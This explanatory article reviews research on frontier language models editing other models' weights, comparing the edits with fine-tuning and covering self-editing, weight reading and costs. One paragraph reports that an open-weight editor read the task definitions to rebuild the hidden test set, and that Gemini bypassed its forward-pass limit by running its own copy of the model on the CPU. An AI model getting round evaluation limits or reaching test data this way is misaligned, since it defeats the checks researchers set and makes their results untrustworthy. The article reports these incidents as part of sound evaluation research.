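The Qwen repair was not compared with fine-tuning. Skianis and Likas (2026) make that comparison for small, well-defined tasks in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They asked editors to make Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights, perform one of six tasks: give a word's antonym, name a country's capital, put a verb in the past tense, translate into French, double a number, or add seven to a number. The editor got 16 examples and the exact format of the test prompt. It could run the model 50 times, with up to 64 texts per run, and each token the model generated counted as another run.

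Without an edit, the model scored between 0% and 3%, usually because it copied the input. With the same 16 examples in its prompt, it averaged 89.3%. Learning a task this way, without any weight change, is called in-context learning. The table shows the average accuracy of the edited and fine-tuned models with no examples in the prompt. Each method had 18 runs, covering six tasks and three random splits of the data. A run counts as unfinished if it reached the limit on the editor's turns or broke off for another reason.

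| Method | Runs finished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 4,358,075 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 545,664 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 494,018,107 |
| LoRA | 18 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 22,020,064 |
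| Fine-tuning one matrix at rank 1 | 18 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 4,358,143 |

Among finished runs, the editors did about as well as fine-tuning, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When unfinished runs are included, Opus 5.5 falls clearly below fine-tuning, which always finishes. Fable 5.1's average rises, because its two unfinished runs had already made almost perfect edits. Gemini had 150 turns per run, while the others had 80. With 80 turns, Gemini finished only one of six runs.

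The editors also had the advantage of already knowing the tasks. In about half of the runs, they wrote extra examples, which covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas used the editors' extra examples for fine-tuning, leaving out any that appeared in the test set, LoRA's average rose to 90.7%. When they restricted the editors to the original 16 examples, Gemini averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning. Fable scored 79.5% on the one data split they tried, and they did not test Opus this way.

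This knowledge is useful if nobody has labelled the data. Given a description of the task and 16 unlabelled inputs, Gemini finished 14 of 18 runs. Those 14 averaged 94% on the test set, and all 18 averaged 83%. But here the editor is writing its own training examples, which could also be used for ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers did not isolate the Python session from the internet or from their project files. Their audit found no sign that any of the four editors had opened the test data. An open-weight model in an additional experiment did read the task definitions and rebuild the test set, and they excluded that run. Gemini also got around the limit on forward passes by writing its own copy of the model's code and running it on the CPU.

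### A key that recognises the prompt

The most common strategy was to copy what in-context learning does to the model. The task vector is the difference between the model's activations at the last token of the prompt when it is given a question with the 16 examples and when it is given the question without them. Earlier researchers had found that adding this vector to the activations makes the model perform the task without examples. The editors wrote the vector into the weights so that the model adds it automatically.

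The sparsest edits did this with a few feed-forward units that were almost unused before. In Qwen2.5, a unit has two lists of incoming weights, g and u, and one list of outgoing weights. For the incoming activations x, it multiplies its outgoing weights by

silu(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The editor finds a key k, a pattern for which k · x is about 1 at the last token of a prompt in the test format and about 0 elsewhere. It sets g and u to αk, where α is a scaling factor, and sets the outgoing weights to the task vector v divided by α × silu(α). When k · x is exactly 1, the unit then adds exactly v. If α is 10 and k · x is only 0.1, it adds less than 1% of v. Each of the three lists has 896 entries, so one such unit takes 2,688 weights.

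ROME also treats a feed-forward layer as a memory with keys and values, but in these edits the key represents a prompt format instead of a subject, and the value a whole task instead of a fact.

Skianis and Likas examined the weights from 87 finished runs. The editor had written units of this kind in 32, changed only the values in 17, and done something else, such as changing embeddings, in 38. They then tested whether the part of an edit they could read accounted for its accuracy. Applying only that part kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of 47 edits. In five others, all by Gemini, a recognisable unit was present but the accuracy came from other changes, so finding a recognisable structure in the weights doesn't prove how an edit works.

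In 95 of 138 runs, the editors used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" although nobody had mentioned these to them, so they didn't discover the task vector for themselves. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, suspects the same of Astra's original results and thinks Astra's abilities probably come from training on earlier experiments by people.

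The recipe worked less well overall without a language model, though. A script that wrote the same kind of unit averaged 59%. It did about as well as the editors on antonyms and capitals, but scored only 37.5% on translation and about 1% or less on arithmetic. Unlike the script, the editors could change their approach when it failed. In one past-tense run, Fable found a wording that the unedited model already answered correctly, then edited the model so that the test format had the same effect as that wording.

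### New wordings and other tasks

The edits work poorly when the prompt format changes, because the key responds to that format. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% for Fable's edits and 31% for Opus's. In-context learning still reached 89%, and rank-1 fine-tuning reached 48%.

This is partly because the editors optimised for the scoring format they had been given. When the researchers showed Astra four wordings and told it that all four would be scored, its average across them rose from 32% to 78%. Its accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the median edit grew to 8.7 million weights. But on five wordings it had not been shown, its edits reached only 20.9%. Fine-tuned models did no better overall, at 17% to 30%, while in-context learning reached 80%.

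The key also barely distinguishes between tasks. On ordinary text, the largest units in the working edits typically stayed at zero, but the other five tasks activated them about two-thirds as strongly as their own task did (a median of 4.0 versus 6.1). If an edit for antonyms is in place and the prompt contains examples of countries and capitals, the unit will still activate and push the model towards antonyms.

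This kind of interference probably explains some of the damage that Skianis and Likas measured. Gemini's edits lowered the model's few-shot accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points. Two of the 16 runs in this average changed only 4,478 weights, so a sparse edit is not necessarily harmless.

The usual test, perplexity on ordinary text, would miss this damage. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts the text. It detects the damage from large edits, but a small edit that affects only one prompt format leaves it unchanged. None of the 44 edits to fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, while 5 of the 14 edits to more than 10 million weights did.

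### Adding an ability by writing its rule

Some results on larger models complicate the conclusion from Gemma 3 270M. Skianis and Likas had Gemini edit Qwen2.5-7B to give the last letter of a word or count its letters, tasks that are hard for a language model because its input is tokens rather than letters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Last letter | Word length |
|---|---|---|
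| No edit, no examples | 0 | 0 |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 68.5 | 85.7 |
| LoRA | 77.5 | 52.8 |
| Edit by Gemini | 99.3 | 100 |

Gemini worked out the answers from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and wrote them into the weights. The model already had some of this ability, but the edits went well beyond what examples in the prompt could bring out. An editor can therefore add to what a model can do if it has an exact rule and can write it into the weights, but there is no such short rule for solving competition mathematics.

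The edit for last letters changed 2.7 billion weights and the one for word length changed 7.1 billion, so neither was targeted in any useful sense. Similar attempts on Qwen2.5-14B failed. The edit for word length scored 16%, and an unfinished one for last letters scored 99% but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

### Reading weights without running the network

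An editor that understood weights as a programmer understands code should be able to say what a network does without running it. To test this, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of small image-recognition networks as plain text and asked it to say, without tools, what the networks had learned.

The language model did well at calculations near the edges of the network. It worked out that one network had stopped training after three updates by using running averages stored in the network. The standard software moves each average a tenth of the way to its new value at every update, so about 73% of the starting value remains after three. The model also found that the output weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10 divided the ten classes into two groups, which were the vehicles and the animals.

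The language model's account of what the networks recognised was much less reliable. It named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset both for networks trained on it and for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It described a satellite-image classifier with near-perfect accuracy as a network that recognised animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 classes, it found the two groups in their new positions but misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order. After he scrambled the weights so that the network's accuracy was below chance, the language model still answered CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

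Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with its memory of well-known datasets, and he found no evidence that it followed the computation through the middle layers. Most of these results come from single runs with one model. The results concern only reading, and Astra's edits may work even if its reading has the same weakness.

Models do better at reading when they have numerical tools. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five models on 42 tasks. Each task's score starts as the fraction of the possible improvement that the model achieved, from 0 to 1. Damage to other abilities lowers the score, by 20% for a 10-point drop on a test of those abilities. Large edits and heavy computation can each lower it by up to another 10%. The table gives the average scores.

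| Type of task | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

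The reading tasks allowed no forward passes, so the high scores on them can't come from trial and error. The best models could also write small game-playing networks without running them. But when the network was a language model, no editor's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. On four tasks that involved reasoning loops like Qwen's, Opus scored above zero on three and Sonnet on one. The researchers did not run GPT-6.1-sol on these four, so its repair score comes from an easier set of tasks.

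Recognising an impossible edit requires working out whether an ability is blocked or the model never had it, which is the difference between the Qwen and Gemma cases. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing on these tasks. An editor that can't make this distinction may waste a session on a model that no small edit can improve.

The scores are lower bounds, because any run with a suspected rule violation counted as zero until someone reviewed it, and nobody had reviewed any. This affected 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42. Some tasks may also be harder than they look, because the reference solutions for half of them used information or methods that the editors were not allowed to use.

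### A model that edits itself

Ling and colleagues let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model receives a list of its weight matrices and other groups of weights, picks one or two, and reads some of their values and statistics. It then proposes a simple change, such as multiplying a block of numbers by a constant. A fixed program applies the change to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice questions. If the copy solves enough more questions than the original, it replaces the original and proposes the next edit.

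Some of these runs worked surprisingly well. The best edited models rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One model more than tripled its MATH-500 score by changing only 16 numbers, which control how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in its first layer. These were the best of many runs, and in a more typical sample the average gain was 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

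There was little evidence that the model based its edits on what the weights do. When the weights were listed by layer, 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer, compared with 3% when they were listed in random order. The numbers in its edits were often copied from what it had just read. The proposal behind one of the best models was described as undoing a mistaken multiplication by −1.9795, but it multiplied by that number again. For another edit, the model's entire explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11," which it had copied from a practice answer.

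Most of the selection therefore came from the program that tested the edits. The program also made mistakes, because a model can do better on a small set of practice questions by luck. With the random list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. Runs in which the original model proposed all the edits did about as well on average as runs in which the edited model proposed the later ones, so these experiments give no evidence that the edits made the model better at proposing further edits.

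Ling and colleagues also replaced the editor with a program that chose edits at random. They tested these random edits and Astra's two published edits on the same model, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Best of 352 single random edits | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Random search over several rounds | 32.8 | 13.6 |
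| Astra's simpler edit | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Best self-edited model | 62.2 | 32.2 |
| Astra's stronger edit | 66.9 | 49.5 |

Astra's simpler edit set 256 columns of one attention matrix to zero, and it worked no better than the best random edit. Its stronger edit removed a direction it had calculated from the model's activations, and the random program could not have produced such an edit. The stronger edit scored far higher than everything else on MATH-500, so Astra's diagnosis clearly contributed something that random search did not.

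On GSM8K, the editor's lead over a small model that couldn't explain its own edits was less than five points. Many different changes seem to improve Qwen's scores, probably because its looping is easy to disrupt. A large gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the editor understood it. Gains on a model without such an obvious fault would be more convincing.

### Does the editor have to be a language model?

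If the useful part is measuring activations and removing a direction, an ordinary program might do it. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes such a program. The program looks for abnormally large weights, then runs the network on good and bad examples to find the directions in which their activations differ most, relative to their normal variation. Depending on what it finds, it shrinks the large weights, removes a direction, rescales activations or calculates a new output layer. It keeps the result only if accuracy improves on separate questions and other abilities don't suffer.

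Yao reports that the program succeeded in 83.3% of cases when it selected an edit automatically, while a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools succeeded in 33.3%. That model is probably much weaker than Astra or Opus, so the comparison doesn't show that the program would beat them.

In one test, the program tried to stop an 8-billion-weight model from overthinking by changing only the weights that score the marker ending its reasoning. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, one such edit brought the model to 84.2% on a programming test. The result depends on which practice answers the program uses. Of the edits based on five different sets of answers, only those from three sets passed the program's own checks, and those averaged 75.4%.

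Yao also proved two limits on edits of this kind. First, removing a direction may harm healthy answers if their activations vary along it, and the possible harm grows with that variation. Second, if all earlier layers stay fixed, a linear edit to one layer can only recombine the activations that already reach it, so two inputs that produce the same activations there will get the same output after any such edit. This could be why ordinary mathematical mistakes are hard to repair in one place. An editor that changes several layers can avoid this second limit.

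A fixed program works when its designer knows what kinds of fault to expect. The script that Skianis and Likas tested failed on tasks where its one construction did not fit. On those tasks, editors that could try something else raised the average from 59% to around 90%. So the language model seems to contribute by choosing among known techniques and revising the choice after a test. This takes some general understanding of networks, but much less understanding of the particular network than the comparison with reading code suggests. Without feedback from running the network, editors have done well mainly on small networks.

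### What an edit costs

Skianis and Likas spent about $779 on 224 editing runs. Astra was the cheapest editor, at about $1 per run, and the others cost $4 to $7. Skianis and Likas don't report a price for fine-tuning, but training a model this small on 16 short examples should take a few minutes at most on one graphics processor and cost a few cents. Trying many settings would multiply that cost, but fine-tuning would probably still be cheaper than most of the editors.

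Editing saves memory on larger models because it doesn't store gradients or optimiser averages. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B would have needed about 120 gigabytes of memory, so Skianis and Likas did not run it. But LoRA also avoids most of that memory use, and they ran it on the same model without difficulty.

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B took far longer, about 20.3 hours according to Инк. Running the small model need not account for much of the compute. Yao counts a training step as three forward passes, so 50 forward passes take about as much compute as 17 training steps on batches of the same size. Most of the compute goes to the editor, which is thousands of times larger than the model it repairs.
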